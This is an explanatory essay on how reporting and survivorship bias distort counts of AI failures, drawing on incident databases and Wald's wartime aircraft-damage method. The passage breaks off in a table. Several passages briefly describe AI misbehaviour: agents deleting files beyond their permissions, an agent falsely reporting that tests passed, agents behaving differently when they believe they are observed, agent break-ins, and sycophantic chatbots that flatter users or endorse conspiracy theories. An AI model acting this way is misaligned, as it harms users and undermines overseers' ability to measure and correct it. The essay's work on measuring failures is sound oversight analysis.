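# Inferring AI failure modes from biased deployment data

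## Why counts of reported failures mislead

Deployment data are records of how an AI system behaves in real use, such as the developer's logs, user feedback and complaints, incident reports and news stories. Developers, regulators and researchers use these records to learn a system's failure modes, the distinct ways it goes wrong. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case, and a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) may delete files outside its permissions. Most people who study these records start by counting failures to find out which modes are common and which are becoming more common.

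Public counts are usually counts of incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The database is a public collection of such events, and its contributors take most of them from news articles. Its editors deliberately leave out many failures. They usually don't record an incident when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, or when a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. They can record a near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. The editors do not rule on whether every allegation is true.

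*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known incident databases. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents at the time, and incident numbers on its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* have since reached 1,697. The other database, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident. Both work mainly from news coverage. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service, while people submit and edit the entries in the AI Incident Database. The two databases cover roughly the same world, but the OECD's incident count is about six times as large.

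### The three factors in a count

The number of failures that reach a record over some period is, on average, a product:

**reported failures = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, measured in conversations, agent runs or miles driven. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the data under analysis. Mengesha and colleagues base their method on separating these three quantities, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Both groups borrow from epidemiology, where doctors see only some of the people who are sick and nobody knows exactly how many were exposed to the disease.

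The count of reported failures is the product of three factors: how much the system is used, how often it fails per use, and what share of its failures people report. If the count doubles from one period to the next, any one of these factors may have doubled, or all three may have risen by 26 percent. We can't tell which happened from the count alone.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. It logged more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The increase may well reflect worse behaviour, but the count would also rise if many more people ran agents that month, or if users became more willing to post about what the agents did. Showing that risk rose would require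 figures for use and for reporting in both months.

Of the three factors, the reporting probability can change fastest. In late September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that put the number of AI agent incidents at least in the tens of thousands. A few days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of "dozens". Most of the jump must have come from someone looking for events that had already happened, because the agents had not become hundreds of times more error-prone in a week. Some of it also came from counting more broadly, since the larger figure covered more than one company and most of the events in it had caused no known harm.

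Publicity about counts can raise later counts. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a story on deepfake fraud at "industrial scale" and credited the finding to a study. An incident database that draws on the news will probably record more deepfake fraud after such a story, whether or not the fraud has increased.

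### A worked example

Suppose people use a system a million times and it has two failure modes. In mode A, an agent deletes a user's files, and the user notices and complains. In mode B, the system puts a plausible but false figure in a long document that hardly anyone checks.

| | Failures per million uses | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Mode B | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

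A is reported more often than B, although B is ten times as common, because each occurrence of A is 25 times as likely to be reported. The same reversal happens whenever the rarer failure mode's advantage in reporting rate is larger than the more common one's advantage in frequency. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the reporting gap is realistic. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm.

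A developer that trusts the ranking will work on the wrong failure mode first, and the drop in reports will make that choice look right. If its engineers eliminate mode A, reports fall from 70 to 20, a drop of 71 percent, but failures fall only from 1,100 to 1,000, a drop of 9 percent. Halving mode B instead would prevent five times as many failures but reduce reports by only ten. The ranking can also change even if the system stays the same. If a news story teaches users to check their figures, and the reporting probability for B rises from 2 to 6 percent, B's reports rise from 20 to 60 and overtake A's.

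The developer could easily correct the counts in this example if it knew the reporting probabilities, since dividing B's 20 reports by 0.02 gives the actual 1,000 failures. In practice, these probabilities are usually the least known of the three factors, and when one is low, a small absolute error in it changes the estimate a lot. If the true probability for B were 1 percent instead of 2, the same 20 reports would represent 2,000 failures.

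The formula also assumes that every report is true and that each failure is counted once, but real collections contain mistaken claims and duplicates. It gives only the average count, and actual counts vary around it. When the expected number of reports is 20, chance alone will often produce anything from about 11 to 29. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who advised the Royal Air Force on hunting submarines, warned about this in a 1941 note, reprinted in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). In his example, engineers calculate that weapon A is 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but operations then bring two successes for A and four for B. If the engineers were right and both weapons were used equally, A would still have two or fewer of the six successes about 18 percent of the time, so this result is only weak evidence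 that B is better.

### Survivorship bias and reporting bias

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. Modes A and B produce one because they have different probabilities of being reported. Survivorship bias is a selection effect in which the worst outcomes destroy the evidence that they happened. Reporting bias occurs when people or systems report selectively, so the reports differ from what happened.

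The bombing war over Germany provides an example of each. Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, recalls working from 1943 as a 19-year-old analyst at Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that attacked German cities by night. German fighters carried guns that fired upward at a steep angle, so a pilot could fly underneath a bomber, where its crew could not see the fighter, and shoot it down. These attacks destroyed thousands of bombers, but Dyson said in a later interview that the analysts learned of the guns only after the war. About 1 percent of the men shot down made their way back to Britain, and when Dyson and a colleague interviewed some of them, most said they had never seen a fighter. This is severe survivorship bias, because the attacks killed or led to the capture of nearly everyone who could have described them.

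Reporting bias also affected data from the same raids. Surviving crews frequently reported that they had destroyed the target when photographs showed that they had missed by several miles. A camera on the aircraft could correct their claims about where the bombs fell, but neither a camera nor a better questionnaire could recover testimony from a crew that died. Software can lose evidence in both ways. An agent that wipes the machine it runs on may also wipe its own log, while one that skips the tests and writes "all tests passed" leaves an intact log containing a false statement.

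The crews' sense of danger shows how the two biases can combine. They feared colliding with other bombers more than they feared fighters, so they tried to avoid the dense stream in which Bomber Command told them to fly. On every trip in the stream they saw near-collisions but almost never a fighter. They also reported many collisions in the distance, though Dyson thought most of these were single bombers breaking up under fire. He looked for figures that did not depend on such sightings. Heavy bombers had made it home after seven collisions over Germany, and on training flights over England, where every crash was known, there were three lethal collisions for each survivable one. If the same ratio held over Germany, 21 lethal collisions had destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 flights, a loss rate of 0.07 percent. The usual loss rate was about 5 percent, mostly from night fighters. The ratio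 may have differed somewhat over Germany, but Dyson trusted the result to within a factor of two, and even if it was ten times too low, collisions were a minor cause of loss. The crews had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, just as counting reports puts A and B in the wrong order.

Bomber Command had one record free of survivorship bias, its list of aircraft that failed to return. Dyson compared experienced and new crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference to the loss rate. This suggested a form of attack that skill could not evade, and Dyson later blamed the analysts for not using the clue to discover the upward-firing guns.

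### What wartime operational research was

Dyson's section was doing operational research, the scientific study of how forces actually carry out military operations, to advise commanders on tactics and equipment. The field began with radar in 1938, when a small civilian team from the Bawdsey research station, on the English coast, studied how to turn radar readings into usable warnings of air raids. According to the Air Ministry, the name "operational research" seems to come from A. P. Rowe, who ran the station. The Royal Air Force had a research section at Fighter Command by the outbreak of war, and added one at Coastal Command under Blackett and another at Bomber Command in 1941. In the United States, according to CNA, the research organisation that grew out of the American effort, a navy captain asked the physicist Philip Morse in March 1942 to bring scientists together to study the hunt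 for German submarines. By the end of the war, 43 of Morse's analysts had worked inside 15 commands. They had also put nearly all the important records of the naval war on punched cards, according to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945). The American statistician Abraham Wald worked on what the damage to returning aircraft implied about the ones that were lost.

These analysts faced a problem similar to that of an AI developer or regulator. They had to judge equipment from whatever records the fighting produced (Blackett lists signals, track charts and combat reports), and the people who wrote those records had a stake in them. Dyson writes that the crew of every ship or aircraft that dropped a depth charge near a submarine was apt to claim a kill. Blackett also observed that new devices were "inevitably put into service relatively untested", so the first months of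 use were really a continuation of the trials. The same is true of a new AI model, because its makers cannot test beforehand everything that millions of users will ask of it. A regulator is even further removed, because it depends on reports that others forward. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but California officials said that one of the best-known cases, in which OpenAI agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, fell short of the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

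The wartime comparison is weaker in two places. First, software can often log every run. Bomber Command could not examine a wreck in Germany, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep each conversation, measure exposure directly, and later search for failures that no user reported. That is a large advantage, but a log may contain a false figure with nothing to indicate the error, and it will not show what the user did with the figure. Developers may also receive no logs from models that people run on their own machines. Outsiders rarely see the logs that exist. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. The comparison therefore fits a regulator or an academic better than a developer.

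The comparison with bombers is also weak because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being observed, while a bomber's fuel tank burned the same way whether or not anyone was keeping count. Suppose that an agent oversteps its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 runs that look like a test and in 5 of every 1,000 ordinary runs. A developer that tests it 10,000 times will see about 10 failures and expect about 100 in the next 100,000 ordinary runs, but there will be about 500. Further testing would only estimate the rate in tests more precisely. Records of ordinary use largely avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them despite their gaps and try to correct for those gaps. However, an agent that can tell when a monitor is reading its work might behave differently in ordinary use too.

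## Tracing how a failure becomes a record

The reporting probability is hard to estimate as a whole, but an analyst can break it into steps and examine each separately. In an appendix to their framework, Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters between a failure and a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. A failure is counted only if it passes all six, so its reporting probability is the product of the six pass rates.

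### Where failures drop out

Detection requires a person or program that can notice something went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot. In some of them, users took up conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users went on believing the theories, so as far as they knew, they had nothing to complain about.

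Attribution requires someone to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a model that scores credit in a non-English-speaking country and penalises residents of certain postcodes. An applicant who is refused a loan may not know that a model scored her, let alone that it marked down her neighbours too. The bank may also replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

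Researchers can study a failure only if a record of it is made and kept. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to follow a trend over a year. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. Their data therefore did not include failures from early 2025 in conversations that nobody had rated.

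A failure is disclosed only if its record reaches someone who reports it. If a hospital's triage model ranks patients wrongly for a week, the hospital has the logs, but it also has legal and commercial reasons to keep them private. Companies say little even about failures that the press has already covered. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 percent of new incidents since then had such a response.

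Capture requires the database to pick up the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, although some run keyword alerts or use machine translation. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and only a regional newspaper in Vietnam covers the story, these contributors may well never see it. The OECD's automated monitor can overcount instead. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count an incident several times if the story stays in the news for months.

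A report is in scope only if it fits the database's definition. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AI Incident Database normally excludes degraded performance unless it leads to something worse. In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become much worse. Fortune (2026) covered the backlash and Anthropic published a detailed explanation, but the database would usually not count an episode like that, however well documented.

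Collections also differ in scope. An MIT tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's entries, and deepfake video generation is the system purpose with the most incidents there. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents and excludes deepfakes. Someone looking for the most common type of AI incident would reach very different answers from the two collections because their rules for inclusion differ.

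### How the filters multiply

The pass rates below are hypothetical. They are for a quiet failure, such as the biased credit score, and a dramatic one, such as a fatal self-driving car crash.

| Filter | Quiet failure | Dramatic failure | Dramatic ÷ quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Attribution | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Recording | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Disclosure | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
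| Capture | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Scope | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| **All six** | **0.025** | **0.56** | **22** |

Out of 1,000 quiet failures, about 25 reach the database, compared with about 556 out of 1,000 dramatic ones. Each filter lets dramatic failures through at most 2.7 times as often as quiet ones, but together the filters let them through 22 times as often. If the database held equal numbers of both, quiet failures would be 22 times as common in the world. Fixing one filter helps only a little. If people disclosed quiet failures as readily as dramatic ones, the share of quiet failures that reached the database would rise from 2.5 to 6.7 percent.

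Each rate in the table applies only to the failures that got through the filters above it. Multiplying rates estimated over all failures will usually give the wrong answer, because failures that are easy to notice also tend to be easy to attribute and tempting to report. Suppose that half of all failures are obvious, and that people notice and report all of those and none of the rest. The overall rates of noticing and reporting are each 50 percent, which multiply to 25 percent, but half of all failures end up in the data.

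### What different sources tend to miss

Mengesha and colleagues drew up the six filters for public databases. Other sources skip some of these filters and add their own.

| Source | How a failure gets in | What the source tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| News-based incident databases | A journalist covers it, and a contributor or a program picks up the article | Slow or diffuse harm, events inside organisations, stories outside the English-language press, technical causes |
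| Legally required reports | A company decides that the event meets the legal threshold | Anything below the threshold, and companies that the law does not cover |
| User ratings and complaints | A user notices the failure and bothers to respond | Failures that please users or that they cannot check, and harm to people who are not users |
| Provider logs | The system runs on the provider's servers, and a search finds the failure | Whatever happened after the conversation, deleted records, and failures that the search does not recognise |
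| Company disclosures | The company investigates and chooses to publish | Failures that nobody investigated or that would be costly to admit |

News-based databases are the easiest for outsiders to use. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, each documented by 1 to 58 reports (4,743 in total). They accept the criticism that press coverage rarely has enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. Transport accidents are an exception, because official investigators publish what they find.

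A dataset combined from several databases can still mostly reflect one of them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from three collections. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. The researchers removed duplicates, so some of the 1,143 may also appear in the other collections, but any pattern in the combined set will largely reflect how the OECD gathers news.

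Legal duties to report could greatly increase disclosure, because they leave companies less choice about whether to disclose. So far these duties are narrow. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, in California and, from 2027, in New York. Companies in the EU report serious incidents to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, but no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. The two American laws apply to a handful of leading developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and do not require publication either.

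Provider logs can capture failures that no user, journalist or regulator reports, but somebody still has to search them. Sharma and colleagues first used a small, cheap model to discard irrelevant conversations. In their checks it kept almost 90 percent of the relevant ones, so roughly one in ten never reached the more careful classifier. Measuring what an automated check misses requires a separate method, and even a perfect search can find only what was logged. In 0.018 percent of conversations, the study found signs that users had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values. The researchers regard this as a likely lower bound, since a user may regret sending a message that Claude wrote and never come back to say so.

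Disclosures depend on who has the time and incentive to publish. Kumar and colleagues drew on 17 kinds of source for their registry, from security advisories to court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. They warn that "counts track who publishes", and the share of their records that involve actual harm depends on which sources are included. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 24 percent of those involved actual harm rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

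None of these percentages measures how dangerous agents are. The registry's overall share of harmful events depends mainly on how many security researchers published that year. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Ranking companies by number of records would be even more misleading, because a company with a good disclosure programme would look more dangerous than a secretive one. The researchers who compiled the registry work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could have affected what they collected.

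### Failures that suppress their own reports

Some failures lower their own pass rates, which we have so far treated as fixed features of the reporting system. This usually happens because the failure affects the person who would otherwise report it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version so that engineers could compare it with the old one. Based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the users seemed to like the new version. The standard tests of behaviour also looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that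 the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update.

Ratings were a poor way to detect this failure because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also added the same kind of ratings to the model's training as a reward, and thinks this probably made the sycophancy worse. Training therefore raised the ratings that the company then used to check the model, so a model could pass the check because it was sycophantic.

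The suppression was far from complete, though. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The number of users probably helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a small minority who disliked the flattery could generate a lot of complaints. The same fault in a product with a thousand users might have lasted for months.

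Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. They then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

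The ratings depended on whether users realised what had happened. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief still got better ratings than average, while those in which a user had acted or made a moral judgement against their own values got much worse ones. This contrast is partly due to the method, because the classifiers often recognised the second group by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also could not show how the same users would have rated a more sober answer. Developers still have good reason not to rank failure modes by thumbs-down ratings, because ratings may improve as a failure that users enjoy and don't notice becomes more common.

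Ratings also leave out people who never used the system. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which secondary school students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images and shared them in group chats. The app did what its users wanted, but the girls in the pictures were not users, so they had nothing to rate.

With Claude Code in 2026, the users complained loudly, and the trouble came in working out what the complaints meant. Anthropic had made three separate changes, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

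- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so that the model would spend less time thinking.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, and the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its choices.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which lowered the score on one test by 3 percent.

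Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, patchy decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One example that engineers could reproduce would have been more useful than many messages saying that the tool "feels worse". Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, and it credits users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

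Several customers told Fortune or wrote online that they had cancelled their subscriptions before the fix. Customers who leave stop sending ratings, so if the unhappiest users leave first, the average rating among the rest can rise without any improvement in the product.

The German upward-firing guns killed a far larger share of the crews who could have reported them, but they left a clue in the loss records, which showed that experience no longer protected crews. *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, a page on the bomber squadron website 429sqn.ca, quotes Dyson as saying that experienced crews had survived better in 1942 but had lost that advantage by 1944.

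Dyson gives conflicting accounts of what his section made of the clue. In a passage in Isegoria's blog post *Between Night Fighters and Collisions*, he writes that his section learned of the weapon too late to counter it and "did not even know that it existed". In the interview, he dates the discovery to after the war. But in the passage on the squadron's website, he recalls that the section had a theory, called "Upward-Firing Guns", to explain why experience no longer saved bombers. Perhaps the analysts suspected the guns but never got confirmation. All three accounts rest on Dyson's memory, so a historian's study of the section's wartime papers would carry more weight.

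### Drawing the path for one's own data

An analyst can trace the same path for any data set to find the filter that differs most between two failure modes, because that filter distorts the comparison most.

1. Choose two failure modes and write down what counts as one occurrence of each.
2. Follow one occurrence of each from the event to its row in the data. At every filter, name the person or program that has to act and anything that might stop them. Leave out filters that do not apply, and add any that are missing, such as a classifier that searches the logs.
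3. Give each filter a pass rate for each mode, counting only failures that got through the earlier filters. Use a range if necessary, and note whether it comes from a measurement, a similar case or a guess.
4. Divide one mode's rate by the other's at each filter, and mark the filter where the two differ by the largest factor. If the ranges are wide, mark the one where the factor could be largest.
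5. Check whether either failure could please, mislead or drive away the person who would report it, or destroy its own log. If it could, extend the range for that filter down towards zero.

In the earlier worked example, users reported 50 percent of file deletions (mode A) but only 2 percent of false figures (mode B). Suppose that the data are complaints to the developer, and that its support staff log every one. These hypothetical pass rates would produce the two percentages:

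| Filter | Mode A: deleted files | Mode B: false figure | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the user notices | 0.90 | 0.04 | 22.5 |
| Attribution: the user blames the system | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Disclosure: the user complains | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| **All three** | **0.50** | **0.02** | **25** |

The developer marks detection on the diagram, since it accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without the diagram, the developer might try to improve its data by making complaints easier to send. If every user who recognised a failure then complained, both counts would rise by about 60 percent, and mode A would still look more common than mode B. Checking the figures in a random sample of documents would work better, because it would find mode B's failures without relying on users to notice them.

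## Estimating fatal damage from the aircraft that returned

A random sample of documents can reveal failures that no user noticed, but only in documents that still exist. Similarly, ground crews in World War II could count the holes in bombers that returned, but not in those that were shot down.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) uses the damage on returning aircraft to estimate the chance that a hit would bring a plane down. Abraham Wald wrote its eight memoranda during World War II for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and CNA published them in 1980. The memoranda correct for survivorship bias and show what this correction requires beyond the damage data.

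### Imagining dummy bullets

An air force knows how many aircraft it sent and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Let aᵢ be the number that returned with i hits, divided by the number *sent*. If 400 aircraft go out and 32 return with one hit, a₁ = 32/400 = 0.08. Let q be the chance that an aircraft survives a hit. In the simplest version, q is the same for every hit, regardless of earlier hits, so the chance of surviving i hits is qⁱ.

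Nobody knows how many hits the lost aircraft took, so Wald imagines that the enemy fired dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft without harming it. Every aircraft would then return, and ground crews could count every hit. Let bᵢ be the share of aircraft that would come back with i marks.

1. With real bullets, only a fraction qⁱ of the aircraft due to take i hits would return. So aᵢ = bᵢqⁱ, which means that bᵢ = aᵢ/qⁱ.
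2. An aircraft that takes no hits returns either way, so b₀ = a₀.
3. With dummy bullets every aircraft returns, so all the b's add up to 1. Without b₀, the rest add up to 1 − a₀.

Putting the first step into the third gives Wald's equation:

**Σ aᵢ/qⁱ = 1 − a₀**

The sum runs from one hit up to the largest number found on any returning aircraft. Every value except q comes from the records. The left side shrinks as q grows, so only one value of q between 0 and 1 solves the equation.

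In Wald's first example, 400 aircraft go out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The equation becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and the solution is q = 0.851. An aircraft has about an 85 percent chance of surviving a hit, so about 15 percent of hits are fatal. Dividing each count by qⁱ then fills in the missing aircraft:

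| Hits | Returned | Would have returned after dummy bullets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **380** | **400** | **20** |

The last column groups the lost aircraft by how many hits they would have taken if the bullets had been dummies. Many actually took fewer hits, because an aircraft is no longer shot at once it goes down. Wald calculated that about 12 of the 20 went down on the first hit and 5 on the second.

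The mathematician Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds the dummy bullets a bit obscure and reaches the same equation by working backwards from the most heavily hit aircraft. Two aircraft returned with five hits. If 85.1 percent survive a fifth hit, then 2/0.851, or 2.35 aircraft, must have been hit a fifth time. Adding the 2 that returned with four hits gives 4.35 that survived a fourth hit, so 4.35/0.851, or 5.1, must have been hit a fourth time. Three more steps give 10.7 aircraft with at least three hits, 36.1 with at least two and 80 with at least one. Since 400 aircraft went out and 320 came back untouched, 80 is the correct total, and no other value of q produces it.

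In the memoranda's second example, 20 percent of the aircraft are missing, compared with 5 percent in the first, and only 30 percent return unhit. Yet q is 0.87, almost the same as before. The aircraft took far more hits, but each hit was about as dangerous. The loss rate depends on both the number of hits and the danger of each, much as a count of reported failures depends on both exposure and the failure rate.

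The method assumes that every lost aircraft went down because of a hit, not because of engine trouble or an empty tank, and that ground crews found every hit on the aircraft that returned. It also assumes that the numbers are large enough to ignore chance and that earlier hits do not make later ones more dangerous. Wald did not have to assume anything about how the hits were spread among aircraft, so the equation would still hold if a few bombers had taken most of them.

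### Which hits are fatal

The fifth memorandum examines which parts of an aircraft are most vulnerable. In its example, 359 of 400 aircraft return, with 202 hits in total, and q is about 0.85. It uses two more quantities for each part i: γ(i) is the part's share of all hits, including those on aircraft that never return, and δ(i) is its share of the hits on returning aircraft.

Let q(i) be the chance of surviving a hit on part i. Out of all hits, a share γ(i)q(i) land on that part and leave the aircraft flying. A share q of all hits leave the aircraft flying, wherever they land. Dividing the one by the other gives the part's share of survivable hits, which is δ(i). Rearranged, this becomes

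**q(i) = q × δ(i)/γ(i)**

If a part's share of the hits on returning aircraft is smaller than its share of all hits, hits there are deadlier than average. Wald calculates the part's share of all hits, γ(i), from its share of the aircraft's area as seen from the direction of attack.

| Part | Share of area, γ | Hits expected from area | Hits seen | Share of hits seen, δ | Chance that a hit is fatal |
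|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 54 | 39 | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 70 | 78 | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 31 | 15.3% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 47 | 54 | 26.7% | 2% |

A hit on the engines is more than seven times as likely to be fatal as a hit on the fuselage. The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, though, so someone who ranked the parts by visible damage would protect it first. The fuel system has almost exactly the number of hits that its area predicts, which makes it about as vulnerable as the aircraft as a whole.

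To find which part accounts for the most losses, we also have to consider how often each part is hit. Of every 100 hits on an aircraft, about 27 land on the engines, and 10 or 11 of those are fatal. Only four or five of the hits elsewhere are fatal. The engines therefore account for about 70 percent of the losses in this example, although they have less than a fifth of the holes in the aircraft that returned.

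### Why the returning aircraft are not enough

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions are enough to determine it. In the first example, q is identifiable. Data from the returning aircraft alone are not enough to determine how deadly a hit to each part is, so Wald also had to use the parts' areas.

He proves this with an aircraft divided into two parts. Suppose that every hit on the returning aircraft is on part 1. The enemy's bullets may never reach part 2, or they may often hit it and bring down the aircraft every time. The returning aircraft would look the same in both cases, but part 2 needs armour only in the second.

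The same ambiguity runs through the engine example. The 39 visible engine hits stay the same in every row below, and only the assumed share of all hits that land on the engines changes:

| Share of all hits that land on the engines | Chance that an engine hit is fatal |
|---|---|
| 16.4% | 0% |
| 19.3% | 15% |
| 26.9% (Wald's figure, from area) | 39% |
| 31.4% | 48% |

All four rows fit the records of the 359 aircraft equally well. The highest figure comes from an idea in Wald's seventh memorandum, for cases where the spread of hits is unknown. He assumes that only the part in question is vulnerable, so it accounts for every loss. This gives that part the lowest chance of survival consistent with the data. For the fuselage, the same reasoning gives a fatal share anywhere from 0 to 31 percent. This range overlaps almost completely with the range for the engines, so we cannot even tell from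 the returning aircraft which of the two is more vulnerable.

Even with enough missions to estimate δ(i) almost perfectly, γ(i) would still be unknown. Wald suggests calculating γ(i) from how the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or measuring it on a test range. The test would replace the imaginary bullets in the derivation with real dummy bullets, fired at an aircraft to record where they land.

Area is an easier substitute for such a test, but the area each part exposes depends heavily on the direction of fire. In an example in the eighth memorandum, the engines make up 24.8 percent of the area that faces a gun firing from straight ahead, but only 9.2 percent of the area that faces anti-aircraft fire from the front and below. Using the head-on figure for anti-aircraft fire would make the engines look far more vulnerable to it than they are, because the low number of engine hits on returning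 aircraft would be mistaken for a sign that aircraft hit there were lost.

That memorandum also separates the damage by weapon. Of 634 aircraft that attack a target, 32 are lost, and the others return with 399 hits. Wald assumes that he knows where each weapon's shots land but not how often the enemy uses each weapon, so he also assumes that the part least vulnerable to a given weapon is about equally safe from all of them. The results again reverse the ranking by visible damage. Anti-aircraft fire causes 294 of the 399 visible hits, but 4.5 percent of all its hits are fatal. The 20-millimetre cannon causes 50 of the visible hits, and 17.5 percent of all its hits are fatal.

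The most dangerous combination is a cannon shell in an engine, which is fatal an estimated 53 percent of the time. That estimate is based on only seven hits seen on returning aircraft, and it would drop to about a third if there had been ten. Few aircraft return with the deadliest kinds of damage, so the most important estimates are often based on the least data.

Separating the weapons also helps with prediction. If the enemy switches from machine guns to cannon, the overall q from last month's missions will overestimate survival next month. Wald recommends studying how survival depends on anything that may change between battles.

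### If each hit weakens the aircraft

A damaged aircraft may be easier to bring down. Let q₁ be the chance of surviving the first hit, q₂ the chance of surviving the second for an aircraft that survived the first, and so on. The equation becomes

a₁/q₁ + a₂/(q₁q₂) + a₃/(q₁q₂q₃) + … = 1 − a₀

For the first example, this is one equation with five unknowns, so it has many solutions. Wald therefore finds the lowest chance of surviving a given number of hits that is consistent with the data, assuming only that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before (q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ q₃ and so on).

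| Hits | Chance of surviving them all if every hit is equally dangerous | Lowest chance if later hits may be more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
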